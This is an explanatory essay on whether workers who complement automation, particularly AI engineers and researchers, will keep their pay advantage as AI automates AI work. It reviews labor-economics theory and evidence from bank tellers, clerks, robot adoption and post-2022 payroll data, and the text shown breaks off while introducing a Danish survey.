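# Will jobs that complement automation stay protected once AI automates AI work?

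## What does it mean for a job to complement automation?

A job complements automation when better or cheaper machines raise the value of the work that people do in it. This helps explain why most adults still have jobs after two centuries of labor-saving machinery, many of them at far higher pay. The engineers and researchers who build artificial intelligence, and the staff who fit it into businesses, now have jobs that complement it, but AI has started to do some of their work. A few ideas from labor economics help in judging whether their advantage will last.

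### Tasks and jobs

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. For example, a machine learning engineer writes code, cleans data, watches training runs, chooses the next experiment and explains the results to whoever controls the budget. A machine may be able to write the code years before it can choose the experiment, so there is often no single answer to whether AI can do "the engineer's job".

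For the same reason, nobody can infer automation's net effect on wages from a machine's productivity alone, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research. Automation may cut demand for labor in the tasks that machines take over, while new tasks may raise it elsewhere. The effect depends largely on which of a job's tasks are automated. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), technology that handles the less expert tasks can raise specialists' pay by expanding demand for the work only they can do. Technology that makes the expert tasks easy can lower pay, since more people then qualify for the job.

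### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

A machine is a substitute for a worker when it can do the worker's task instead, and a cheap substitute pushes the worker's pay down. A complement is a worker or task that becomes more valuable when another input gets cheaper or better. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the labor economist David Autor (2015) writes that as excavators spread, a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally earn less.

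Autor claims more broadly that automation tends to complement whatever it cannot replace, because most work needs several inputs and a gain in one does not remove the need for the others. He illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, one failed step ruins the whole product. If a product takes three steps and two of them each succeed half the time, raising the reliability of the third from 80 to 90 percent lifts the chance of a good product by only 2.5 percentage points. If machines bring the other two steps up to 99 percent, the same improvement adds almost 10 points, which makes the person responsible for the third step about four times as valuable even though they do the same work.

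A task is a bottleneck when it limits total output because everything else depends on it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that if AI made all software free, output would rise, but only by a limited amount, because software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. The same post reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, but total output rises by just 19 percent because the other half limits it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a smaller example: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This kind of bottleneck limits growth, but it is good for the pay of the people who make those decisions.

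### A wage that doubles and then collapses

In a competitive market, the wage tends towards the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more hour of work. An employer who offers less loses the worker to a rival, and one who offers more loses money on that hour. Average output per worker can be a misleading guide to wages. A factory that one technician can run has very high output per worker, but a second technician would add no output. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* (2015) argues, against Autor, that evidence of computers raising productivity is not enough to show that they raise the marginal product of labor.

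A small example shows how the marginal product of labor can move in both directions. Suppose a good is worth 1 and takes one hour of task A and one hour of task B to make. If people do both tasks, an hour of labor earns 0.5.

Now a machine can do A for almost nothing. Everyone moves to B, where an hour of work finishes a whole good and earns 1. Pay has doubled, though nobody has become better at B, because A is almost free and B is the bottleneck. This is partial automation, which leaves some necessary tasks to people.

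Earnings per hour double only if two conditions hold. First, buyers must want twice as many goods at the old price, because the same workforce now produces twice as many. If the price drops to 0.5, an hour earns 0.5 again and customers get the whole gain. Second, new workers must stay out. If B is easy to learn, people will arrive from worse-paid trades and bid the wage down. Autor names both conditions and cites an extreme case, from outside automation, in which the second failed. When rising house prices made real estate brokerage more lucrative, so many people became brokers that their average pay did not rise at all.

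Then a machine becomes available that can do B at a cost of 0.1 an hour. An employer can now make the good without human labor for little more than 0.1, and nobody will pay a person more than 0.1 for an hour of B. The wage falls to a tenth of its peak and a fifth of its starting level. This is full automation, because no task requires a person. For the worker, it is a case of the disappearing complement, because a machine now also does the task that made the worker valuable alongside automation. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes the same reversal in an early growth model. Wages rise with output while computers do few jobs, but once machines that can replace people are worth buying, wages fall with the price of computers.

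In the last step, the machine's rental price caps the wage, and that price can stay far above the cost of running the machine. If only a few B machines exist and more take years to build, firms will bid up the rent to as much as 1, which is what an hour of B brings in, and a person doing the same task will still earn close to 1. The rent also stays high if the machine has a better use, since an owner who can earn 5 an hour from drug research won't rent the machine out for task B at less than 5. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith bases his case for lasting, well-paid human work on such limits: shortages of compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on) and possible restrictions on the land and energy that data centers may use. These limits protect the wage for as long as they hold, but if machines become plentiful, the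 rental price will fall and lower the cap on the wage.

But once B machines are plentiful, competition also pushes the price of the good towards 0.1, so a worker who bought nothing else could afford as much of it as before. The worker is poorer because food and housing still cost the same. The loss is therefore clear for a single trade, but less clear for a whole economy in which machines make nearly everything cheaper at once. The economist Phil Trammell warns against extending the conclusion from a single trade to the whole economy without further assumptions.

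### Elasticity and the labor share

In the example, tasks A and B are needed in fixed proportions, so no amount of A can make up for a missing hour of B. Within task B, an hour of machine time fully replaces an hour of human time. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. These two cases are the extremes, with an elasticity of zero between tasks A and B and an infinite one between the person and the machine at task B.

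When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes a shrinking share of spending and more of the money goes to the other inputs, so economists say the inputs mostly complement each other. Above 1, the cheaper input takes a growing share and the inputs mostly replace each other. In the model that Jones and Christopher Tonetti presented in a talk for Princeton (2026), the elasticity between tasks is below 1, so automation creates bottlenecks even while it speeds up growth. Arguments about AI and pay can easily confuse this elasticity with the one between AI and people within a task. Tasks may strongly complement each other even if AI replaces the person almost perfectly within each one.

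Rising pay is also compatible with a falling labor share, which is the part of total income or output that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, calculates it by dividing workers' compensation over a period by output in the same period. In the earlier example, if the machine that takes over task A costs 0.1 an hour instead of almost nothing, the person at B earns 0.9, up from 0.5, but the labor share falls from 100 to 90 percent.

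Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, hold that automation always lowers labor's share of the value that production adds, whether pay rises or falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) estimates that with an elasticity of substitution of 2 between labor and AI, a ten percent expansion of AI raises the wage but raises output per worker by about one percentage point more, so labor's share falls. In that model, the wage falls only at elasticities beyond the range of existing estimates. As Trammell notes, total wages are output multiplied by the labor share, so whether they rise depends on whether the growth in output outweighs the fall in the share.

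### Todd's advice

Benjamin Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, turned this reasoning into career advice. Todd, who cofounded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, claims that AI lowers the value of skills it has mastered and raises the value of those it hasn't. He identifies four kinds of skill that should become more valuable, each of which protects against a way the worker at task B could lose out.

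Some skills are hard for AI because they involve work that has left little training data, lacks a clear measure of success or takes years to show results, such as building a company. No machine on the market can do this work. Deploying AI takes other skills, including deciding which problems to give it, writing specifications, checking its output and building data centers. These skills have become more valuable because AI has become cheap. The version of Todd's article on the 80,000 Hours site, *How not to lose your job to AI*, contrasts them with bespoke tailoring in Naples. AI cannot easily replace a tailor, but deploying AI doesn't require tailoring, so Todd expects the market value of tailoring to roughly keep pace with global income rather than outgrow it.

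In the first of Todd's remaining two kinds, workers benefit because they produce something that people want much more of as it gets cheaper. Cheaper and easier taxis led people to ride far more often, whereas cheaper tax filing doesn't lead people to file extra returns. In the second, workers benefit because they have a skill that others are slow to learn. A restaurant can find new servers quickly, while an electrician who specializes in data centers is harder to replace and can keep a raise for longer.

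Todd suggests looking for skills that pass at least two of these tests, and his most practical tip is to learn to use AI on real problems. He does not promise permanent safety. He says average wages may rise for a time before they fall, just as bank teller employment grew for two decades alongside cash machines and then shrank with online banking. Either way, he recommends learning the same skills, benefiting from higher wages while they last and saving more money. A later book chapter, 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, adds that automation drives wages down only when it is nearly complete. Even if that is true of average wages, it may not help workers like the shovel expert, whose tasks were automated early.

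What counts as hard for AI also changes quickly. In mid-2025, Todd wrote that AI could handle software tasks of up to about an hour. The later chapter says AI beats most human experts at short coding tasks, and that this claim will almost certainly be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

### Why AI work is the hard case

AI work is the engineering, research and deployment that produce AI systems and put them into use. It looks like an excellent choice by Todd's tests. Making AI 1 percent better is worth more as AI becomes more valuable, so he expects the remaining bottlenecks in AI research and development to become much more valuable. 80,000 Hours applies this argument to machine learning engineers. It says machines are taking over much of their work while the parts that only people can do are becoming more valuable, and it cites fast-rising salaries as evidence. But Todd also lists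 coding and applied mathematics, which these engineers also need, among the skills with an uncertain future.

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) sort workers by their place in production instead of by skill. Translators and routine coders do tasks that AI can replace. Doctors and teachers use AI without competing with it. Machine learning engineers and researchers build it. As AI improves in this model, the pay of replaceable workers falls, the pay of doctors and teachers keeps pace with total output, and the pay of the builders grows faster than output because other employers have to compete with the AI sector for them. The result for builders depends on Jackson and Kanik's explicit assumption that AI cannot substitute for them.

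That assumption is harder to defend in AI work, where the job that complements the machine is building the machine. Engineers who make AI better at writing code and running experiments widen the range of tasks it can do, including some of their own, whereas a skilled excavator driver does nothing to bring the self-driving excavator closer. For a while, each task that AI takes over may tighten the bottleneck at the remaining tasks and raise the pay for them, as happened at task B, but the same progress may then automate those tasks too.

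The question about AI work therefore has two parts. The first is whether these people earn more because AI depends on the tasks they do, and not merely because investors have put a lot of money into their industry. The second is whether that gain will last once AI can do those tasks too.

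## Did earlier automation raise the pay of workers who complemented it?

Before generative AI, automation raised pay for many workers who did the tasks that weren't automated. The gain was a few percent in the most careful estimates, and the better-paid jobs often became scarcer. The evidence comes from banks, offices and factories. The best-known case, the bank teller, is more about employment than pay, but it helps explain when automating part of a job leads employers to hire more people for the rest.

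### Bank tellers

Cash machines hand out money and take deposits, as bank tellers do. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers also grew, from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015). The economist James Bessen gathered the figures from scattered sources. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) lists the spread of bank branches as one of his two explanations for the growth in tellers.

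Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, but banks opened many more branches, and total teller employment rose for two decades, until about 2008. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Technology and business writer Wladawsky-Berger (2024) says computer systems also let more bank staff sell credit cards, loans, mortgages and investments.

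Then customers began to bank online. The Richmond Fed's *Branch Banking* describes how many realized they no longer needed a bank nearby, and closures jumped, especially among large banks. The closures came fairly late, since Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counts slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007. The decline in tellers therefore probably began with fewer tellers per branch. Online banking eliminated the visits in which tellers talked with customers, so it didn't need to match those conversations.

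### How demand decides the number of jobs

Suppose a bank has 100 branches with 21 tellers each, or 2,100 tellers. Cash machines cut the number per branch to 13, which leaves 1,300. To employ 2,100 tellers again, the bank would need about 162 branches, an increase of 62 percent. With 140 branches, it would employ 1,820 tellers.

The number of urban bank branches in the United States grew by more than 40 percent between 1988 and 2004, while tellers per branch fell by more than a third, according to an article quoted by the commenter paxys on the forum Hacker News. In the example, a similar increase of 40 percent restores about two thirds of the lost jobs. Nationally, however, the number of tellers rose by about 5 percent, though that count covers different years and includes branches outside cities.

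Whether a bank has a use for 62 more branches depends on how strongly its customers respond to lower prices. If tellers' pay makes up half the cost of a branch, cutting their number by 38 percent lowers the cost by 19 percent, excluding the cost of the machines. Even if the bank passes on the whole saving, a price cut of about a fifth must bring in 62 percent more business to keep every teller employed. Economists call the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent cut in price the price elasticity of demand. Here it would have to be above 2. If tellers were the only cost, the price would fall by 38 percent and an elasticity of 1 would be enough. Buyers therefore have to respond more strongly to preserve jobs when the workers' pay is a smaller share of costs.

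The cash machine probably saved fewer tellers' jobs than the usual account implies. Customer demand alone seems unlikely to explain the growth in bank branches, and the article that paxys quoted also credits deregulation, which allowed banks to open more of them as cash machines spread.

Demand can also run out. People who own few shirts will buy more when shirts get cheaper, but they may stop once they have enough. British textile makers mechanized much of their production in the eighteenth century, but 80,000 Hours notes that the industry remained one of the country's largest employers, with over a million workers. Employment fell a generation later, after further automation and stronger foreign competition.

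The familiar figures on bank tellers count machines, branches and workers, so they provide almost no evidence about pay. There is little reason to expect a large raise, because pay is protected when few outsiders can do the remaining task, and plenty of people can learn to talk to bank customers.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, test this idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. In their framework, someone who can do a job's hard tasks can also do its easy ones, but not the reverse, so the hard tasks limit who can do the job. Workers must also do every task in the job that machines don't.

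Pay should therefore rise when computers take over a job's easy tasks and fall when they take over its hard ones. Employment should move the other way, because more people can do the job without its hard tasks, while Autor and Thompson think fewer people qualify for the work that remains without the easy ones.

Autor and Thompson illustrate this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks no longer did basic bookkeeping but still solved the problems that required training. Inventory clerks no longer kept records or calculated prices but still counted and stocked goods. The pay figures below are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

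| | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent and their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks had started out better paid, but their pay fell by 13 percent while their employment rose by 175 percent. Multiplying pay by the number of workers shows roughly how much employers spent per hour on each group. That total fell by about 5 percent for accounting clerks, because their higher pay did not make up for the lost jobs, and more than doubled for inventory clerks.

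Taxi drivers resemble the inventory clerks. Drivers used to stand out by knowing the streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge common, as Thompson explains in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. 80,000 Hours estimates that ride-sharing apps cut drivers' pay by about 20 percent and tripled their number.

The explanation is more convincing for pay than for the loss of half a million accounting jobs. In the framework, anyone who could not do the hard tasks was already unqualified, so removing the easy ones disqualifies nobody. In the formal model, employment in an occupation that loses its easy tasks falls only relative to occupations that new workers are entering. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may also have fallen because clerks became so productive that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. In that case, as in the earlier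 bank example, demand was too weak to use the time that the machines saved.

### Measuring expertise by its vocabulary

To study more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not rely on pay. They scored each task in official job descriptions by its wording. A task scored higher if its words were rare in ordinary school and college reading and tended to appear in only a few subjects. They reasoned that a writer who wants to be understood will use a word like "conduit" only when avoiding it would take a much longer explanation. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

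The method is ingenious but rough. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, although they earn less than half as much, and executives score too low because their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Overall, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 log points more in 2018. (For small differences, a log point is about one percent.) When Autor and Thompson account for workers' education and the broad type of occupation, the differences shrink to 7 and 12 log points.

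They then compared descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018, using a language model's numerical representations of meaning to help match tasks that were worded differently. For file clerks, for example, the task of punching data onto cards had disappeared by 2018, and entering data into computer systems had been added.

In occupations whose remaining and added tasks required more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. An increase of one standard deviation in expertise predicts 18 percent higher pay, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation predicts about 5 percent lower employment. The number of tasks matters separately. An occupation with 10 percent more tasks tends to have about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent higher employment.

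But most jobs moved by far less than a full standard deviation. Average expertise rose fastest in clerical and administrative work, and even there it rose by only about 0.12 standard deviations in 38 years. At the estimated rate, that predicts a pay increase of about 2 percent. The accounting clerks' 39 percent fits the pattern but is much larger than usual.

Autor and Thompson also tried to isolate the effect of computers. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, the kind that follow explicit rules, and nothing else had changed. Pay rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell in those with a predicted loss. The calculation is impossible for bank tellers, because in 1977 every task in their job description counted as routine. By that measure, the selling and advising that tellers later did was largely an addition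 to the job.

### Robots in Danish and Dutch factories

Average pay in an occupation can rise because its workers get raises or because its lower-paid workers leave. Records that link individual workers to their employers help separate these causes. Customs data on imported robots show which firms automated and when.

*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2021) used such records for Denmark from 1995 to 2015 and matched 454 cases of robot adoption with similar firms in the same industries. Firms that adopted robots expanded output by 20 percent and cut their wage bill for production workers, such as welders and assemblers, by 20 percent. But their total wage bill rose by 8 percent because they hired more technicians, engineers and researchers.

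Humlum estimated the effect on wages across the economy with a model in which firms decide whether to buy robots and workers decide whether to change occupation. In the model, robots raised average real wages by 0.8 percent. Technical workers gained 3.3 percent, while production workers in manufacturing lost 5.4 percent. Older production workers lost the most, because they had less time to benefit from a new occupation. If nobody had been able to change occupation in response to robots, the production workers' loss would have been eight times larger.

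The result therefore depends heavily on how easily workers can change occupations. But Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, find that American workers' chances of moving into a better-paid occupation have fallen sharply since 2000, and they attribute part of the fall to industrial robots.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed workers in Dutch industry from 2009 to 2020, when 218 firms in their data adopted robots. After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay fell by 5.4 percent for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as those in routine blue-collar jobs, and rose by 3.4 percent for everyone else. The loss equals Humlum's figure, but his is a model's estimate for production workers throughout manufacturing, while the Dutch figure comes from directly comparing pay at firms that bought robots.

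Both effects shrink when Acemoglu and colleagues track the same people over time. The gain for workers who complemented the robots drops to 1.5 percent. The loss for the others drops to about 1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A gap of about 2.3 percent between the two groups within the same firm remains clear. The effects shrink mainly because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots couldn't do. This difference in workers accounts for about half of the apparent gain from complementing robots.

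The 1.5 percent figure is the cleanest of these estimates of what a worker gains by complementing a machine, and it is modest. It may leave out raises that take many years to arrive, since the data cover only 12 years and some firms adopted robots near the end of that period. Job losses may also be unusually small in the Netherlands, where the law makes it hard to dismiss workers.

Workers whose tasks robots could not do also earned more when their firm's competitors automated, presumably because demand for them rose across the industry. Their employers did worse, with hours worked falling by 6 percent for a one standard deviation increase in competitors' robot adoption. At firms that adopted robots, output rose by about 15 percent and employment by 4 percent, but labor's share of value added fell by almost 5 percentage points, and most of the extra income did not go to workers.

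### Inventions that augment and inventions that automate

Some inventions replace an occupation's work, as welding robots do for welders, while others extend what the occupation can produce. The same occupation often faces both kinds. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate their effects. They collected new job titles in the United States from 1940 to 2018, linked them to census records, and used patents to measure each occupation's exposure to each kind of invention.

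Inventions that complemented what an occupation produced raised demand for its workers and led to new kinds of work in it, while inventions that automated its tasks lowered demand and slowed the appearance of new work. Luohan Academy's *New Frontiers*, a summary of a talk by Autor on the study, reports that employment rose with complementary inventions and fell with automating ones, and that pay did the same after an adjustment for changes in the workforce. The adjustment partly answers the objection that pay rose only because better-paid people replaced worse-paid ones.

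However, *New Frontiers* finds that automating inventions reduced demand for labor more in the four decades after 1980 than before, while augmenting inventions did not raise it any more than before. An occupation with the same mix of inventions would therefore have done worse in the later period.

Automation can also leave people better off by creating new work, which adds tasks instead of raising the value of old ones. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes a follow-up study by the same economists, which found that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs that had appeared since 1970. These jobs pay more because they require expertise that few people have yet. Many AI jobs fit this description. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that American statistical agencies did not recognize "data scientist" as an occupation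 before 2018.

But the new jobs seldom go to the people who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson observe that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became programmers. Better-paid work elsewhere is therefore limited comfort to a worker in a shrinking trade.

### Whose pay went up?

The same caution applies to the accounting clerks. Someone who was 30 in 1980 was 68 in 2018, so the two pay figures mostly describe different people in similar jobs. The later average also leaves out everyone who would have become an accounting clerk if the occupation had not shrunk by a third. Autor and Thompson tried to measure how much of the change in occupational pay came from changes in the workforce and how much from employers paying more for the same kind of worker. Both seemed to contribute, but the data were not precise enough to separate them with confidence.

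In studies that follow individual workers, the effect of automation on pay depends heavily on whether they keep their jobs. *The effects of automation on worker wages* (Madon, 2025) reviews earlier research in which workers who stayed at their original plants benefited from automation, while those who had to find a new employer took substantial pay cuts. A worker who correctly expects the remaining jobs to pay more can therefore still lose if someone else gets those jobs.

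### When the next machine arrives

In Autor and Thompson's formal model, automation moves from easier tasks to harder ones. A worker's pay rises while machines take over tasks easier than the hardest one the worker does. When machines take over that task too, pay drops suddenly, because anyone can do what is left. This is the same rise and collapse as in the example of tasks A and B, except that some simple work always remains for people.

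Most occupations had not reached the drop by 2018. Four came close: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and similar tools. Employment in all four shrank dramatically under automation and foreign trade. Autor and Thompson find that routine automation cut employment in the way their framework predicts, but the result is statistically clear only when they exclude these four. They explain that the four contradict the model's assumption that every occupation keeps some tasks machines cannot do. Excluding them is sensible in a study of partial automation, but it removes the cases closest to full automation.

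Past machines were also narrow. A computer could do only what programmers could spell out in advance, which left people the tasks they could do but not put into rules, such as recognizing a face or making a persuasive argument. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson say AI differs mainly in its ability to learn such tasks from examples. A Dutch welding robot did not learn the maintenance engineer's job in the years after a firm installed it, so that robot did not threaten the engineer's raise. Pay data since the arrival of generative AI are a better test of what happens without this limit, though they cover a much shorter period.

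Handloom weavers may be the closest historical parallel to today's AI engineers. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, but weavers still had to turn it into cloth, so they complemented the machines. Inventors had to design a separate machine, the power loom, to automate weaving, and the textile industry's boom lasted about a generation. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers "quite rapidly" after 1815, according to Joel Mokyr and colleagues, whom Autor and Thompson quote. Bank tellers had about two decades between the spread of cash machines and their own decline. Those intervals gave workers time to earn the higher pay, save some of it and steer their children towards another trade. None of these studies measures how much pay rises, or whether it has time to rise at all, when employers expect the next machine within a few years.

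## Who has gained and who has lost pay since generative AI arrived?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the clearest losers have been young people trying to enter occupations whose tasks AI can do. They have lost out mainly because employers hired fewer of them, while pay within those occupations has barely changed. Experienced workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs and gained a little pay at best. Some people who build AI are paid extremely well, but economists have studied them much less than the office workers who use it.

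### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most recent American evidence comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used the payroll company ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

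Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three groups. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

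Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and departures from exposed jobs became rarer. Because this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, its losses hardly show in the totals. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 percent, against 6 percent for the whole sample. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a joint project of ADP and Stanford, that highly exposed jobs for young people were down 3 percent in July 2026 from a year earlier, the 34th month of contraction in a row.

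To see whether AI was replacing or helping workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its model Claude. The data distinguish requests that hand a task over to the model from those in which a person works on the task with it. Where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment of the youngest workers grew by about 10 percentage points less. Working jointly with AI predicted higher employment among older workers, by 2.4 points at ages 41 to 49 and 1.5 points from age 50. Both results are in the direction predicted by the theory of substitutes and complements, but the gains for older workers are at most a quarter the size of the shortfall for the youngest.

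### Is AI the cause?

Other changes at about the same time may also have affected young workers' employment. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may have made firms less willing to hire beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of those now leaving college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for the features of each occupation. The table covers firms with records going back to 2018 and shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

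| Adjusted for | Shortfall in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, although the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and captures effects on makers of goods better than effects on office work. Adjusting for education halves the estimate, but that adjustment may not be appropriate. AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and if that is why graduates are struggling, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The smaller estimate is closer to the truth if graduates are struggling for unrelated reasons. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

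Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and then lost 30. About 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, and the other 17 took these occupations below their position in 2018 and 2019. If the fall had been only a return to normal, it would have ended in late 2022. Even so, AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline from its first month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues help to run, reports that with the broadest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier declines mainly to other causes.

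ADP's clients also don't represent the whole economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. Results from the two sources are very similar for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but differ for education, health and public administration. The finding therefore looks solid for private white-collar work but doubtful for young workers as a whole. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Dallas Fed, 2026) likewise finds a link between exposure and falling employment only among the young, and infers that AI has raised overall unemployment only slightly.

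The largest well-documented loss of pay is among new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that graduates of the most exposed majors start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them go into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees.

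These results conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates of all kinds, including those whose majors have little to do with AI. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and comparisons of pay within exposed occupations also leave out that graduate, who never entered one. Salaries for young software developers can therefore be stable even if young people who trained to be software developers have lost a lot of income.

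### Experienced workers

If AI complements experience, pay should be rising for experienced workers in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little sign of this in base salaries, which followed similar trends across ages and levels of exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Starting pay for older new hires rose modestly faster in those jobs. Base salary excludes bonuses and company shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI, so the data may miss some gains. Employers are also slow to change salaries, and AI may have made some expert tasks easier while removing routine ones, which would push pay in opposite directions.

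*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, by Davis at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, examines wage growth in 205 occupations after fall 2022. Exposure to AI alone had no relationship with wage growth, but a pattern appeared when Davis separated occupations that reward experience from those that don't. Davis measured that reward as an experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation earn more than beginners. The premium is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and over 100 percent for lawyers, with a median of 40 percent across occupations.

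In occupations with no experience premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI. At the median premium, the difference was close to zero, and at the 90th percentile, wage growth was 0.2 points higher with more exposure. Davis explains this pattern using Autor and Thompson's account of easy and hard tasks. Textbook knowledge is the expert part of a beginner's job but the routine part of an experienced worker's, so the same software can replace beginners while freeing experienced workers for more valuable work.

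The gain is small, however. Wage growth in the average occupation was about 2.2 points above its prepandemic trend over the period, roughly ten times the gain. Occupations that reward experience also differ from others in many ways besides their response to AI, and Davis compares occupations rather than tracking individual workers.

Davis finds larger changes in computer systems design, an industry that builds and runs software for other firms. Average weekly pay there rose by 16.7 percent after fall 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, while the industry's employment fell by 5 percent. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. A firm with 80 experienced engineers on $120,000 and 20 beginners on $60,000 pays an average of $108,000. If it halves the number of beginners, the average rises by about 5 percent, to roughly $113,000. The slowdown in hiring young people probably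 explains some of the industry's increase in the same way.

Total wages, or pay multiplied by employment, grew by about 11 percent in the industry most associated with programming, only slightly more than the roughly 10 percent for the country. Employers there spread that growth over fewer workers, while national employment rose by 2.5 percent.

Other estimates disagree on whether AI has raised or lowered pay. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* associates exposure with slightly higher hourly wages and suggests that some uses of AI may raise pay while others lower it. Chicago Fed researchers found that wages rose between 2019 and 2024 regardless of exposure, according to a summary by CFO Dive. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimates that real wage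 growth fell by 6.7 percent in occupations that use AI heavily, with no effect on employment. The losses were largest among the lowest earners and not statistically significant among the highest.

Apollo's estimate deserves less weight than the payroll records. It compares occupational averages, which changes in the workforce can distort, and the 24.3 percent loss it reports for service workers is very large for a technology that had been in wide use for about two years. It does agree with Davis's findings on one point, that AI seems to hurt pay most in jobs where experience adds little to pay.

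### Chatbot users in Denmark

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, which may be far from what workers use it for. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly about their AI use. Their latest survey, in late 2024, reached 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, from software developers and journalists to teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024.

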